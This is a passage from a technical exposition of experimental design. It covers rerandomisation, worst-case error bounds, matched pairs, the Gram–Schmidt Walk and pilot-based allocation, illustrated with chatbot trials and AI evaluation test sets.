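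Under certain priors, the assignment with the smallest Mahalanobis distance also has the highest expected performance. Redrawing for balance can therefore improve the part of the λ-weighted score that depends on the experimenter's own prior, but it weakens the robust guarantee.

### How much precision balance adds

The error in a trial's estimate has two sources. One is the groups' difference on the recorded covariates, and the other is their difference on everything else. Rerandomisation shrinks the first and leaves the second alone. If R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the covariates explain, Morgan and Rubin show that the variance of the estimate falls by

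(1 − v) × R²

where v is the fraction of the covariates' chance imbalance that remains. With k covariates and an acceptance limit a,

v = P(χ²ₖ₊₂ ≤ a) / P(χ²ₖ ≤ a)

Here χ²ₖ is the sum of k squared independent standard normal variables, and M has approximately this distribution in large samples under simple random assignment. The formula assumes equal group sizes, normally distributed averages of covariates and outcomes, and a treatment that adds the same amount to everyone's outcome.

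The table gives the reduction in variance when the covariates explain half of the variation, so no design could achieve more than a 50% reduction by balancing them.

| Share of draws accepted | 2 covariates | 10 covariates | 50 covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48.7% | 34.5% | 18.3% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 39.7% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 27.0% |

If a trial with 60 programmers accepts only the best-balanced 5% of draws, it is about as precise as a simple randomised trial with 117 programmers when balancing two covariates, and with 92 when balancing ten. A stricter limit helps little when there are few covariates, because the 5% limit already achieves almost all of the possible gain in precision.

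The table also shows why an experimenter should not balance on every covariate she has recorded. Suppose her first two covariates explain 50% of the variation. If she adds eight more and still accepts 5% of draws, the ten together would have to explain about 71% to match the original gain.

The groups must also be the same size to keep the estimate exactly unbiased. If they are, swapping the treated and untreated groups leaves the distance unchanged, so every participant still has a 50% chance of treatment. Unequal group sizes break this symmetry. In one of Morgan and Rubin's examples, three participants have covariate values of 0, 1 and 2, and two of them get the treatment. The group averages match only if the middle participant is untreated, so requiring perfect balance always produces the same assignment. The estimate is then always 1/2, while the true average effect is 1/3. Morgan and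 Rubin suggest dividing participants into several groups of equal size, rerandomising, and merging groups afterwards. *Rerandomization with Diminishing Covariate Imbalance and Diverging Number of Covariates* (Wang and Li, 2021) shows that the bias disappears in large samples if neither group is too small a share of the whole.

### What redrawing does to the guarantee

The standard randomised trial with n participants loses at most √(1/n) compared with full knowledge, whatever the prior. The fourth proposition of Banerjee and colleagues gives the corresponding limit for the best of K draws:

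expected loss ≤ 2√(ln K / n)

One way to derive this starts from a single draw, which leads to the wrong decision with a probability of at most exp(−nd²/4) if the true difference in success rates is d. The assignment the experimenter keeps can lead to the wrong decision only if at least one of the K draws would have, and the probability of that is at most K × exp(−nd²/4). This bound is below 1 only if d is greater than 2√(ln K / n). When d is at or below this threshold, the expected loss is at most d. When d is larger, mistakes become rare so quickly that the expected loss stays below the threshold.

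| Participants | One draw | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A bound of 0.30 means that the decision could reduce the success rate by up to 30 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee, because deciding by coin toss, without the trial, would lose at most 50 points. To guarantee a loss of at most 5 points, the experimenter would need 400 participants with one draw and about 7,400 with the best of 100 draws. For the trial with 60 programmers, the bound for the best of 60 draws is 0.52, which is worse than the coin's 0.50.

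Banerjee and colleagues call their bound conservative. The derivation allows for the balance rule picking a misleading assignment whenever one is available, which would happen only if good balance on the recorded covariates went together with poor balance on something important. A small trial probably loses far less than the bound, but the proposition doesn't rule out a loss that large.

The bound rises very slowly with K. In a trial with 1,000 participants, going from 100 draws to a million raises it from 0.14 to 0.24. It also holds for any way of choosing among the K draws, not just picking the most balanced one. Banerjee and colleagues suggest using this freedom to win over partners who dislike lotteries. A hospital manager who wants the busiest wards to get a chatbot first could choose her favourite among 20 random assignments, and the trial would keep most of its protection.

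The third proposition covers the opposite extreme, where K is at least 2ⁿ. The trial then loses more than a fixed multiple of ξ however many participants it has, just as a fixed design does. Here ξ measures how much sceptics still doubt once they know the results for every tested combination. With 20 participants, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten who get the treatment, so 2²⁰ draws, about a million, will almost certainly include the best-balanced assignment. Usually only its mirror image, with the two groups swapped, is as well balanced, so hardly any randomness remains.

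Nobody will reach this extreme by redrawing in a trial with 60 participants, because 2⁶⁰ is about a billion billion. But an experimenter can reach it with software for integer programming, a technique for finding solutions under exact constraints, which can search directly for assignments with a very small imbalance. With faster methods like this, she loses a warning that she would get from redrawing, where a long wait is a sign that few assignments meet her limit.

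### Choosing how strict to be

Banerjee and colleagues recommend setting K to the number of participants, n, or to 100, whichever is smaller. With K no larger than n, the bound shrinks towards zero as the trial grows, and 100 draws are nearly always enough to get an assignment among the best 5%. They call this a subjective compromise. An experimenter with λ close to 1 might want more draws, and one facing hostile referees might want fewer.

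Their fifth proposition deals with choosing at random from a set of acceptable assignments. If these make up a share p of all assignments, the expected loss is at most

2√(ln K / n) + (1 − p)ᴷ

for whichever K of at least 2 makes this smallest. The second term is the chance that K draws contain no acceptable assignment. With 1,000 participants, the bound is about 0.14 if p is 5% and 0.19 if p is 0.1%.

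To use this result, the experimenter has to know p, which she cannot tell from an absolute limit on imbalance alone. Suppose her rule is that the two groups may differ by at most a tenth of a standard deviation on each of ten independent covariates. In a trial with 1,000 participants, about 30% of random assignments meet this rule. With 60 participants, only about six in a million do. With 20 participants, there is probably no such assignment, a problem that *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments* (2016) also mentions for small samples. If she instead accepts the best-balanced 5% of assignments, p is 5% whatever the size of the trial. She can still use the Mahalanobis distance for this, by first simulating a few thousand assignments and setting the limit where 5% of them pass.

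Accepting a fixed 5% of draws may be too loose for a very large trial, where the experimenter can reject more of them. Wang and Li proved that, under two main conditions, the accepted share can shrink as the sample grows so that the estimate becomes as precise as it would be with perfectly balanced covariates. The share must fall fast enough for the number of covariates, because each extra covariate makes close balance harder to find. But it must stay well above the error in the normal approximation used for the confidence intervals. Both conditions can hold only if the number of covariates is small compared with the logarithm of the sample size. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 7 and that of a million is about 14, so even ten covariates is a lot for samples of these sizes.

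Wang and Li later studied the best of K draws and reached a similar result when K grows as a power of the sample size and the number of covariates is moderate. Their result agrees well with the rule of keeping K below n, although they were concerned with valid confidence intervals, while Banerjee and colleagues were concerned with the worst prior. Both results hold as the sample size grows without limit, so they don't give the right K for a trial with 200 people.

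### Testing after a selected draw

The usual formula overestimates the standard error after rerandomisation. The true standard error is smaller than under simple random assignment, but the formula estimates it from the variation within the groups. When the groups are more alike, more of the total variation lies within them, so the estimate goes up. As a result, confidence intervals are too wide and tests are more likely to miss real effects.

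A randomisation test avoids this by repeating the draw on a computer. The experimenter starts by supposing that the assistant makes no difference to anybody, so that every programmer would have had the same score in either group. She then generates, say, 999 new assignments by exactly the rule she used for the real one. If she kept the best of 100 draws, each new assignment must also be the best of 100, which takes 99,900 draws in all. For each new assignment she calculates the difference between the groups, using the real scores. The p-value is

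p = (1 + number of replays with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + number of replays)

If 19 of the 999 replays produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 20/1,000, or 2%. Replaying simple random draws instead would compare the real difference with differences from draws that the rule would have rejected.

This works only if she wrote the rule down before she drew. Somebody who redraws until the groups look about right has no rule to repeat. Morgan and Rubin say that all the objections they know of, except the problem with the usual formulas, concern this kind of unplanned redrawing.

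The test also needs enough acceptable assignments. Twelve participants can be split into two groups of six in 924 ways, and the best-balanced 5% contains 46 assignments. These form 23 pairs that differ only in which group gets the assistant, so swapping the groups reverses the direction of the difference but not its size. A test that counts effects in both directions therefore can't give a p-value below 2/46, or 4.3%, however well the assistant works. If the rule allows only the single best balance, Wang and Li put the smallest possible p-value at 0.5 with equal groups and 1 with unequal ones, so the test could never reject the null hypothesis. Morgan and Rubin advise against having fewer than about 1,000 acceptable assignments.

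A randomisation test answers a narrow question, namely whether the treatment affected anybody at all. For a confidence interval around the average effect, the experimenter can use the distribution of the estimate in large samples. Its error behaves like

√V × (√(1 − R²) × ε + √R² × L)

where V is the variance under simple random assignment, ε is a standard normal number, and L is what the redrawing leaves of the covariates' part, a number with an average of zero and the variance v given above. She estimates V and R² from the data, simulates ε and L many times, and reads off the middle 95% of the results. Wang and Li derive shorter intervals of this kind for the best of K draws as well.

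### If the analysis adjusts for the covariates anyway

An experimenter can also keep the first draw and adjust for differences between the groups afterwards with a regression. Morgan and Rubin quote a formula from Cox for how much this reduces the variance. With 60 participants and ten covariates that explain half of the variation in the outcome, the average reduction is about 42%. That is more than rerandomisation achieves when it accepts the best-balanced 5% of draws (34.5%), but slightly less than when it accepts only the best 0.1% (44.0%). With 1,000 participants, regression reduces the variance by 49.5%, close to the maximum of 50%.

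Ribeiro Junior and Branson (2025), in *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?*, reviewed the case for combining rerandomisation with covariate adjustment. In large samples, rerandomising adds no precision if the analysis adjusts for all the balanced covariates. It still helps if some of them are missing from the analysis, for example because privacy rules forbid keeping them. If the balanced covariates explain 50% of the variation in the outcome and the remaining ones explain 30%, the missing ones account for 0.2/0.7, or 29%, of the variation that the regression leaves unexplained. Rerandomisation can remove most of that part.

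Ribeiro Junior and Branson also simulated trials with between 100 and 1,000 participants and ten correlated covariates, accepting the best 1% of draws. Rerandomising did not make estimates adjusted by linear regression more precise, even with 100 participants. It did improve estimates adjusted by a more flexible method based on random forests, which predict outcomes by averaging many decision trees, and it helped most in the smaller samples. The gains were modest when outcomes depended on the covariates in a complicated way. In the simulation with the larger gains, the covariates explained about 95% of the variation in outcomes, which few trials with people could match. Ribeiro Junior and Branson conclude that rerandomisation improves the precision of adjusted estimates, but this seems too broad, since only one of their two adjusted estimates became more precise.

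The review's stronger argument is that rerandomisation reduces disagreement between analyses. After a single random draw, a plain difference in averages and a regression can give noticeably different results, and so can two regressions with different covariates. An analyst who tries many of them can report the one with the smallest p-value. Rerandomisation leaves less imbalance to correct, so the results differ less, and a sceptical reader has less reason to worry about which analysis the experimenter chose. In large samples, the average squared gap between the plain difference and the regression is multiplied by v. With ten covariates and accepting only the best-balanced 5% of draws, the gap falls to 31% of its value under a single draw.

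### Balanced random test sets

The same idea works for choosing test cases. The evaluator draws K random sets of 200 prompts from her pool of 10,000 and keeps the set whose average features are closest to the pool's. The Mahalanobis distance then measures the difference between a set's averages and the pool's, rather than between the averages of two groups.

For a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a prompt is sensitive, a proportional stratified sample gets 40 sensitive prompts out of 200 more directly than redrawing does. Redrawing is more useful when there are too many features to stratify on, such as a prompt's length, topic and language and the failure rate of earlier models on it. Morgan and Rubin recommend combining the two methods in trials by stratifying on the most important covariates and rerandomising to balance the rest.

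Wang and Li observe that the difference between two groups in a trial is, apart from a rescaling, the total of a simple random sample. The formula for the gain should therefore apply approximately to test sets too. For test sets, it doesn't require the assumption that a treatment affects everyone equally, because each prompt has only one result. If two features explained half of the variation in failures, keeping one of the best-balanced 5% of samples would reduce the standard error in the running example from 1.63 to about 1.17 percentage points. Half is a lot to expect when failures are rare, though. Correcting the results after the test, using the same features, can also achieve much of the gain.

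However, discarding unbalanced samples, which survey statisticians call rejective sampling, changes the inclusion probabilities. In a trial with two equal groups, swapping the groups in any acceptable assignment gives another acceptable assignment, so each unit is still equally likely to be in either group. This symmetry is missing when an evaluator samples 200 prompts from 10,000, because swapping the chosen and unchosen prompts would give a sample of 9,800.

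Suppose a pool of five prompts has difficulty scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, with an average of 4. The evaluator draws two prompts and keeps them only if their average score is within 1.5 of the pool's. Five of the ten possible pairs pass.

| Difficulty score | Pairs that pass | Chance without the rule | Chance with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | with 4, with 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | with 3, with 4 | 40% | 40% |
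| 3 | with 2, with 4 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 | with 1, with 2, with 3 | 40% | 60% |
| 10 | with 1 | 40% | 20% |

The evaluator's rule halves the hardest prompt's chance of selection. If the model fails only on that prompt, its true failure rate is 20%, but the average failure rate in accepted samples is 10%. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is unbiased again if it uses the new inclusion probabilities. If the evaluator tightened her rule from 1.5 to 1, only the pairs (2, 4) and (3, 4) would pass. The hardest prompt could then never be selected, so no weighting could make the estimate unbiased.

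The distortion is much smaller in larger samples, because one unusual prompt hardly moves the average of 200. Suppose the evaluator balances two features and accepts only the best-balanced 5% of samples. For a prompt whose features lie three standard deviations from the centre of the pool, the chance of selection falls by only about 1.7%, from 2% to 1.97%. In a sample of ten, it would fall by about a third. With 200 prompts, the evaluator can therefore use the plain average without much worry. With ten or twenty, she should simulate the whole procedure many times, count how often it selects each prompt and weight the results accordingly.

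Keeping the best-balanced of many samples also weakens the worst-case guarantee. If a model fails on half of the pool, a single random sample of 200 misses the true rate by 10 points or more about 0.5% of the time. One of 100 samples may well be this far off, and the evaluator would keep it if it had the best balance. She can guarantee only that the probability of this is at most about 50%, which is 100 times 0.5%. For a miss of 15 points or more, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.3%, so she is still protected against very large errors.

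It is unclear whether any published evaluation of an AI system has used rerandomisation. The studies that Wang and Li list come from the social and biomedical sciences, but many experimenters don't mention their redraws, so some AI evaluators may have redrawn without reporting it. If an evaluator uses a public seed to prove her draw is honest, she should also publish the number of draws K, the list of features and the balance measure beforehand, so that the seed determines both the K samples and the choice among them.

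## Designs that cap the worst-case error

An experimenter who redraws assignments for balance has only a loose limit on how much harm this could do if the covariates turn out not to matter. But she can calculate the worst-case mean squared error of an estimate exactly. It depends on how strongly the assignments of different units are related.

### How dependence enters the error

Suppose a company tests a medical chatbot at n hospitals. Each hospital has a 50% chance of getting the chatbot, and experts then score how well its staff answer patients' questions, in points above or below a reference level. Let zᵢ be +1 if hospital i gets the chatbot and −1 if not, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be its scores with and without the chatbot. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the average effect doubles every observed score, because the experimenter had a 50% chance of observing it. It then adds the doubled scores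 from the treated hospitals, subtracts those from the untreated ones and divides by n. If the groups are the same size, this equals the difference between their average scores.

A treated hospital contributes 2aᵢ to the total, but its true effect is aᵢ − bᵢ, so the error is aᵢ + bᵢ. An untreated hospital contributes −2bᵢ, and the error is −(aᵢ + bᵢ). With μᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ, the error of the whole estimate is the sum of all zᵢμᵢ divided by n. Squaring this and averaging over all possible draws gives a formula that Harshaw and colleagues use to compare designs:

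mean squared error = μᵀCov(z)μ / n²

Cov(z) is a table with a row and a column for every hospital. The entry for two hospitals is the probability that they get the same treatment minus the probability that they get different ones, and the diagonal entries are all 1. If every hospital tosses its own coin, the other entries are zero and the mean squared error is Σμᵢ²/n². The error depends only on the sum of each hospital's two scores, not the difference between them, so the experimenter can compare designs without guessing how well the chatbot works.

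The ratio of a design's mean squared error to that of independent coin flips depends on the pattern of scores and can be above or below 1. Its highest possible value is the largest eigenvalue of Cov(z). For n hospitals, Cov(z) has n eigenvalues. Each is the ratio for one particular pattern, and the ratio for any other pattern is a weighted average of them.

The eigenvalues add up to n because the diagonal entries do, so their average is 1 and the largest is at least 1. Independent coin flips achieve this minimum, since all their eigenvalues are 1. This is the reasoning behind Wu's minimax result for full randomisation. Any dependence between assignments lowers the error for some patterns and raises it for others. Harshaw and colleagues conclude that no design is best for all outcomes, because for any two designs with different tables, each has a lower error than the other for some pattern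 of scores.

### Four hospitals, four designs

Suppose there are four hospitals, where A is large and northern, B is large and southern, C is small and northern, and D is small and southern. The company could toss a coin for each hospital, or choose two of the four at random to get the chatbot. It could also match the hospitals by size, pairing A with B and C with D, and toss a coin within each pair. Or it could group A with D and B with C, which balances both size and region, and toss a single coin to decide which group gets the chatbot.

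In a random half-and-half split, any two hospitals get the same treatment with probability 1/3 and different treatments with probability 2/3, so their entry in Cov(z) is −1/3. With matched pairs, the entry is −1 for two hospitals in the same pair and 0 for two hospitals in different pairs. The table lists the eigenvalues of Cov(z) under each design, with the pattern of scores that corresponds to each eigenvalue.

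| Pattern of scores | A coin for each | Random half | Matched pairs | One fixed partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large hospitals high, small ones low | 1 | 4/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Northern hospitals high, southern ones low | 1 | 4/3 | 2 | 0 |
| A and D high, B and C low | 1 | 4/3 | 2 | 4 |

Every column adds up to 4. The fixed partition has no error for the three patterns the company could foresee, but all its possible error is in the last pattern, which neither size nor region explains. Its disadvantage grows with the number of units. With 60 hospitals, the largest eigenvalue would be 1 for independent coins, 1.02 for a random half and 2 for matched pairs, but 60 for one fixed partition.

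Most experimenters prefer groups of equal size to independent coin flips, and the row of zeros shows why. If all hospitals have similar high scores, the scores cancel out between equal groups, but independent coin flips may put three hospitals on one side. For a yes-or-no outcome coded as 1 or 0, Sudijono and colleagues show that the worst mean squared error is 4/n with independent coin flips and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, compared with 1/(n − 1) for a random half. Subtracting one half from every outcome before computing the estimate lowers the worst-case error for independent coin flips to 1/n.

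### When matched pairs win

Matched pairs work well when the members of a pair would have had similar scores. The next table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error), in points, for two sets of scores that the chatbot does not change.

| Scores | A coin for each | Random half | Matched pairs | One fixed partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A +10, B +8, C −10, D −8 | 9.1 | 10.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
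| A +9, B −9, C −9, D +9 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 18.0 |

In the upper row, size accounts for nearly all the differences in scores, and matched pairs reduce the typical error of a random half more than sevenfold. In the lower row, each pair consists of opposites, and pairing increases the error by about a fifth.

This difference between gain and loss is typical. If the scores of paired hospitals have a correlation of ρ, pairing multiplies the mean squared error of a random half by about 1 − ρ. With ρ = 0.5, twelve hospitals in pairs are about as informative as 24 without pairs. If the company pairs them on something irrelevant, ρ will be close to zero and the mean squared error will hardly change. It doubles only if ρ is −1, which is possible but unlikely, because the company would have to pair opposites every time without knowing it.

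### The Gram–Schmidt Walk

Pairing becomes difficult with many covariates, because few hospitals will resemble each other in size, region, budget, staffing and patients' ages all at once. The Gram–Schmidt Walk design of Harshaw and colleagues balances many covariates together and lets the user limit the worst-case error in advance.

The design first adds n artificial covariates to each hospital's real ones. Each artificial covariate is 1 for a single hospital and 0 for all the others, so no assignment can balance it. A parameter φ between 0 and 1 sets how much the artificial covariates count relative to the real ones. If φ is 1, only the artificial covariates count, and the design amounts to a separate coin toss for each hospital. If φ is close to 0, the design gives almost all the weight to balancing the real covariates.

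All hospitals start at 0, halfway between the chatbot (+1) and no chatbot (−1). The computer picks one hospital at random as the pivot. It then calculates how the other undecided hospitals should move, for each unit that the pivot moves, to minimise the imbalance of the extended covariates. These hospitals and the pivot can move forward or backward along this path until one of them reaches +1 or −1, so there are two possible steps. The computer chooses between the steps at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their lengths, so the shorter step is more likely. A hospital that has reached +1 or −1 stays there. The pivot keeps its role until it has an assignment, and then the computer picks a new one. At least one hospital gets its assignment in each round, so the walk takes at most n rounds.

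The odds make the average movement zero in every round, so each hospital still has a 50% chance of getting the chatbot and the estimate is unbiased.

Suppose A is the first pivot among the four hospitals, with size as the only covariate (+1 for large, −1 for small) and φ = 0.5. For each unit that A moves, B moves a quarter of a unit in the opposite direction, and C and D each move a quarter of a unit in the same direction as A. If A ends up with the chatbot, B is at −1/4, so its chance of getting the chatbot has fallen from 50% to 37.5%, and the chances of C and D have risen to 62.5%. Following every branch of the walk to its end gives an eigenvalue of 0.28 for the pattern in which large hospitals score high, and 1.24 for the other three patterns in the table. The design therefore removes most of the error due to size and adds about a quarter to the other kinds.

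Harshaw and colleagues prove that, for any covariates, the worst-case mean squared error is at most 1/φ times the minimax value. With φ = 0.8, the worst-case error can be at most 25% higher than with independent coin flips. With φ = 0.5, it can at most double, which is also the limit for matched pairs. In the example with four hospitals, it rises by only 24%, which is well below the limit because the limit must also hold for the least favourable covariates.

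Very small values of φ are a poor choice. Lowering φ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the guaranteed error by about 10% if the covariates predict the outcome perfectly, but raises the limit on the worst-case error tenfold. Harshaw and colleagues suggest a lower φ when the experimenter has good covariates, such as an earlier measurement of the same outcome, and a φ close to 1 in large samples.

The design balances only averages and other linear functions of the covariates, so an experimenter who suspects that very small and very large hospitals are alike has to add a covariate to capture this. It also doesn't fix the group sizes, and might give the chatbot to all four hospitals. A modified version keeps the groups equal in size, but the proof of the 1/φ limit does not cover it.

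### A comparison on 296 firms

Harshaw and colleagues tested the design on data from an experiment that offered insurance to small firms in Egypt. They used 296 firms and 13 covariates, which explained 42% of the variation in profits, and drew a million assignments from each design. The table gives errors relative to those from independent coin flips. They constructed the "adverse" outcome to be bad for all the designs that strongly pursue balance, and the "predictable" outcome is the sum of the covariates.

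| Design | Largest eigenvalue | Typical error, profits | Typical error, adverse outcome | Typical error, predictable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin for each | 1.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random half | 1.04 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Matched pairs | 2.05 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.37 |
| Rerandomisation, 0.001% accepted | 1.54 | 0.57 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| Gram–Schmidt Walk, equal groups, φ = 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 0.54 |
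| Gram–Schmidt Walk, equal groups, φ = 0.1 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 1.22 | 0.23 |
| One optimised partition | 296 | 0.14 | 2.72 | 0.26 |

The simulation slightly overestimates the eigenvalues, which should be exactly 1 and 2 for independent coins and matched pairs.

For profits, more than half of the improvement over independent coin flips came from making the groups equal. The walk with φ = 0.1 and very strict rerandomisation gave similar precision. The walk's main advantages are that it needs only one pass through the firms, where rerandomisation needed about 100,000 draws for each assignment it accepted, and that its user can limit the worst-case error in advance. Under rerandomisation, the user doesn't know the worst case beforehand.

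The single optimised partition was by far the most precise design for profits, with one seventh the error of independent coins, so an experimenter with firm beliefs might prefer it. For unfavourable outcomes, however, its typical error could be 17 times that of independent coins, and the adverse outcome in the table is far from its worst case. The covariates explained little of the other real outcome, whether the firm had hired anyone. On that outcome, this partition did 15% worse than independent coins, while the other designs did as well or slightly better.

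### Single partitions and lotteries

In *Optimal A Priori Balance in the Design of Controlled Experiments*, Kallus derives designs from what the experimenter assumes about covariates and outcomes. He first looks for the single assignment with the smallest worst-case error, and picks at random if several are equally good. If the experimenter assumes nothing and no two hospitals have identical covariates, every equal split is as good as any other, so a random half of the hospitals gets the treatment. If she assumes that hospitals with similar covariates have similar scores, the result is matched pairs. If she assumes that scores change linearly with the covariates, usually only one partition is best, and she flips a coin to decide which side gets the treatment.

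The best-balanced partition is extremely precise if the assumption is right. To show what happens if the assumption is wrong, Kallus constructed outcomes for which this partition puts all the high scorers on one side. With 64 units, the variance of the estimate is 0.06 for a random half, 0.07 for a design with eight blocks of similar units, 0.13 for matched pairs and 4 for the best-balanced partition. He concedes that the example is contrived, but points out that calling it contrived requires an assumption about which outcomes are plausible.

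Kallus also optimises over lotteries, which assign a probability to each partition. The best lottery's worst-case error is no larger than the best single partition's, because using one partition and tossing a coin to decide which group gets which label is also a lottery.

For the four hospitals, a lottery over partitions can lower the worst-case error. There are three equal partitions, and each is bad for exactly one pattern of scores. Suppose one of these patterns holds but nobody knows which, and differences by size or by region could be twice as large as the unexplained difference between A and D on one side and B and C on the other. If the mean squared error of independent coin flips under the unexplained pattern is set to 1, the worst-case mean squared error is 5.3 for a random half, 4.0 for the partition that balances size and region, and 2.7 for the best lottery. That lottery picks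 the balanced partition with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/6.

However, the best lottery is no better than the best partition if a single covariate has a straight-line effect. Finding either is also computationally hard, so Kallus uses approximate methods to find the lottery for larger trials.

In *Properties of restricted randomization with implications for experimental design*, Nordin and Schultzberg (2021) study what happens as a design draws from fewer possible assignments. In their example with four units, assigning a random half to treatment gives a mean squared error of 2.5. The units can be split into two pairs in three ways. Using only one of these splits gives an error of 0.25, 1.0 or 6.25, and drawing from two of them gives 0.63, 3.25 or 3.63. The average is 2.5 in each case, but with fewer splits the lowest possible mean squared error is lower and the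 highest is higher. Nordin and Schultzberg prove that this holds in general. Restricting a design by irrelevant covariates therefore doesn't increase the error on average, but it makes a very large error more likely.

The number of acceptable assignments can be misleading, however, because a thousand assignments may be nearly the same. Nordin and Schultzberg measure this with the assignment correlation, which is the average squared correlation between two assignments in the design, leaving out mirror images. It is about 1/(n − 1) for a random half and 2/n for matched pairs, and it approaches 1 when all the assignments are near copies or near-mirror images of one another. It roughly equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues divided by n². Nordin and Schultzberg recommend tightening the balance rule only until the assignment correlation starts to rise. In their simulations, strict designs usually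 had no problem, but outliers could force some units to always be in the same group.

### Choosing the design and the estimate together

The results so far apply when the estimate is fixed and only the design varies. Two papers from August 2026 are about finding the best combination of design and estimate.

For a yes-or-no outcome without covariates, the coin-tossing procedure of Sudijono and colleagues has the lowest possible worst-case error. It counts the results that favour the treatment, meaning successes with it and failures without it. If 60 of 100 results favour the treatment, the usual unbiased estimate of the effect is (2 × 60 − 100)/100 = 0.2. The procedure then shrinks this estimate towards zero, by an amount that a computer can calculate for trials with up to a few hundred participants. This reduces the worst-case error most in small trials, but it makes the estimate less accurate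 when the effect is large.

Sudijono and colleagues also checked how the procedure performs outside the worst case. When they gave equal weight to every possible list of individual outcomes, the procedure had the smallest error on nearly all of them as the trial grew. But most of these lists imply an effect close to zero, which favours shrinking the estimate. When they instead gave equal weight to every combination of the numbers of people who benefit, are harmed or don't respond, the standard trial usually had the smaller error. The new procedure doesn't use covariates and has no established method for confidence intervals yet, so they support continued use of the standard trial.

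*A Design-Based Minimax Theory for Network Experiments* drops the assumption that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another unit's outcome. Suppose 60 programmers work in ten offices of six, and everyone in an office picks up tricks from colleagues who have a coding assistant. The researchers want to estimate the direct effect of giving the assistant to one person when none of her officemates has it. Each office can have at most one programmer in that position, so the researchers can observe at most ten.

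The paper represents such clashes as a conflict graph, which links any two potential outcomes that no assignment can reveal together. The lowest possible worst-case error depends only on this graph. In the example, the paper's bounds put the mean squared error at roughly 1/10 instead of 1/60, apart from constant factors, and no design or estimator can avoid this increase. If the researchers compare giving the assistant to everybody with giving it to nobody, the bounds also depend on colleagues of colleagues, which usually makes the effect harder to estimate. The upper and lower bounds don't always match, and the paper conjectures that much sharper ones may be too hard to compute.

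### When an AI evaluator needs such a design

Many AI evaluations don't need any of these designs. If two models can answer the same prompts, there is no assignment to balance. In a trial with a thousand users, randomly assigning half to each arm and then adjusting for the covariates by regression gets nearly all the available precision.

These designs are useful when the evaluator has few units, knows a lot about each of them, and can observe each under only one condition. Examples are hospitals trying out a chatbot, red-team testers who can each see a system for the first time only once, and expert annotators who each learn one of two grading guides. Unlike adjusting for characteristics by regression, balancing them beforehand doesn't use up any results. With twelve annotators and ten recorded characteristics, a regression would have to estimate the effects of all ten characteristics, the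 overall level and the effect of the guide from only twelve results, leaving none to measure the error.

If one covariate clearly matters most, such as an annotator's accuracy on earlier tasks, matched pairs are simple and easy to explain. However, a two-sided randomisation test needs at least six pairs to reach the usual 5% level. Six pairs allow 64 assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 3.1%. With five pairs it is 6.3%. If many covariates are of similar importance, the Gram–Schmidt Walk with φ between 0.5 and 0.8 seems a reasonable choice, because its worst-case error is at most 100% above the minimax error when φ is 0.5, and at most 25% above it when φ is 0.8.

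She can check any design before the trial, as Harshaw and colleagues recommend. She draws many thousands of assignments, averages the products zᵢzⱼ for every pair of units to estimate Cov(z), and computes its largest eigenvalue. A value near 2 means her mean squared error could at most double compared with independent coin flips. A value close to the number of annotators means her balance rule allows practically only one partition, and she should loosen the rule or drop some covariates.

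## Allocation that adapts to results

In all the designs so far, the evaluator chooses the allocation before seeing any results. But the Neyman allocation of her 200 gradings (117 to routine prompts and 83 to sensitive ones) depends on how much outcomes vary within each stratum, which she can learn only by testing.

She could grade a small pilot sample first and use the results to divide the rest of her budget. She could run a cheaper model on the whole pool to predict where the tested model will be uncertain. Or she could reconsider the allocation after every result. All three methods can save a lot of testing, but they can go wrong when the early signals are misleading.

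### A pilot followed by a main round

Suppose she grades 20 prompts from each stratum as a pilot. She then divides the remaining 160 gradings by Neyman's rule, treating the pilot's standard deviations as if they were the true ones. Statisticians call this the plug-in rule. If the failure rate on routine prompts is 2%, about two thirds of pilots contain no routine failures. The measured standard deviation for routine prompts is then zero, and the rule assigns all 160 remaining gradings to the sensitive prompts. She grades no more routine prompts, so her estimate of their failure rate stays at zero.

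If the pilot does contain a routine failure, the rule has her test more than 100 further routine prompts, which pull the estimate back towards 2%. She therefore corrects estimates that are too high but not those that are too low. Her estimate of the overall failure rate averages about 4.7% across all pilots, instead of 5.6%. Her typical error is about 1.6 points, no better than with a simple random sample.

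*When and How to Pilot* (2026) describes the same problem in trials with two groups, where an unlucky pilot can send everybody in the main round to one group. The loss comes from trusting a small estimate of variation, even if outcomes don't vary much in the population. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) keeps the pilot small while the main round grows without limit, and finds that the plug-in rule can be less precise than balanced randomisation. This happens when outcomes vary about equally in both groups, which leaves little to gain, or when extreme outcomes are common, which makes a small pilot measure the variation badly.

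In the running example, two changes solve the problem. The evaluator reserves at least 60 of the 160 main-round gradings for each stratum. She also calculates a separate estimate from each round and combines them using weights she fixed beforehand, such as 0.2 for the pilot and 0.8 for the main round. The pilot estimate is unbiased because she chose its split in advance. The main-round estimate is unbiased whatever the pilot showed, as long as she draws a new sample from the full strata. The weighted average is therefore unbiased too. Her typical error is now about 1.4 points, compared with 1.54 for the proportional split and 1.36 for the Neyman allocation with full knowledge.

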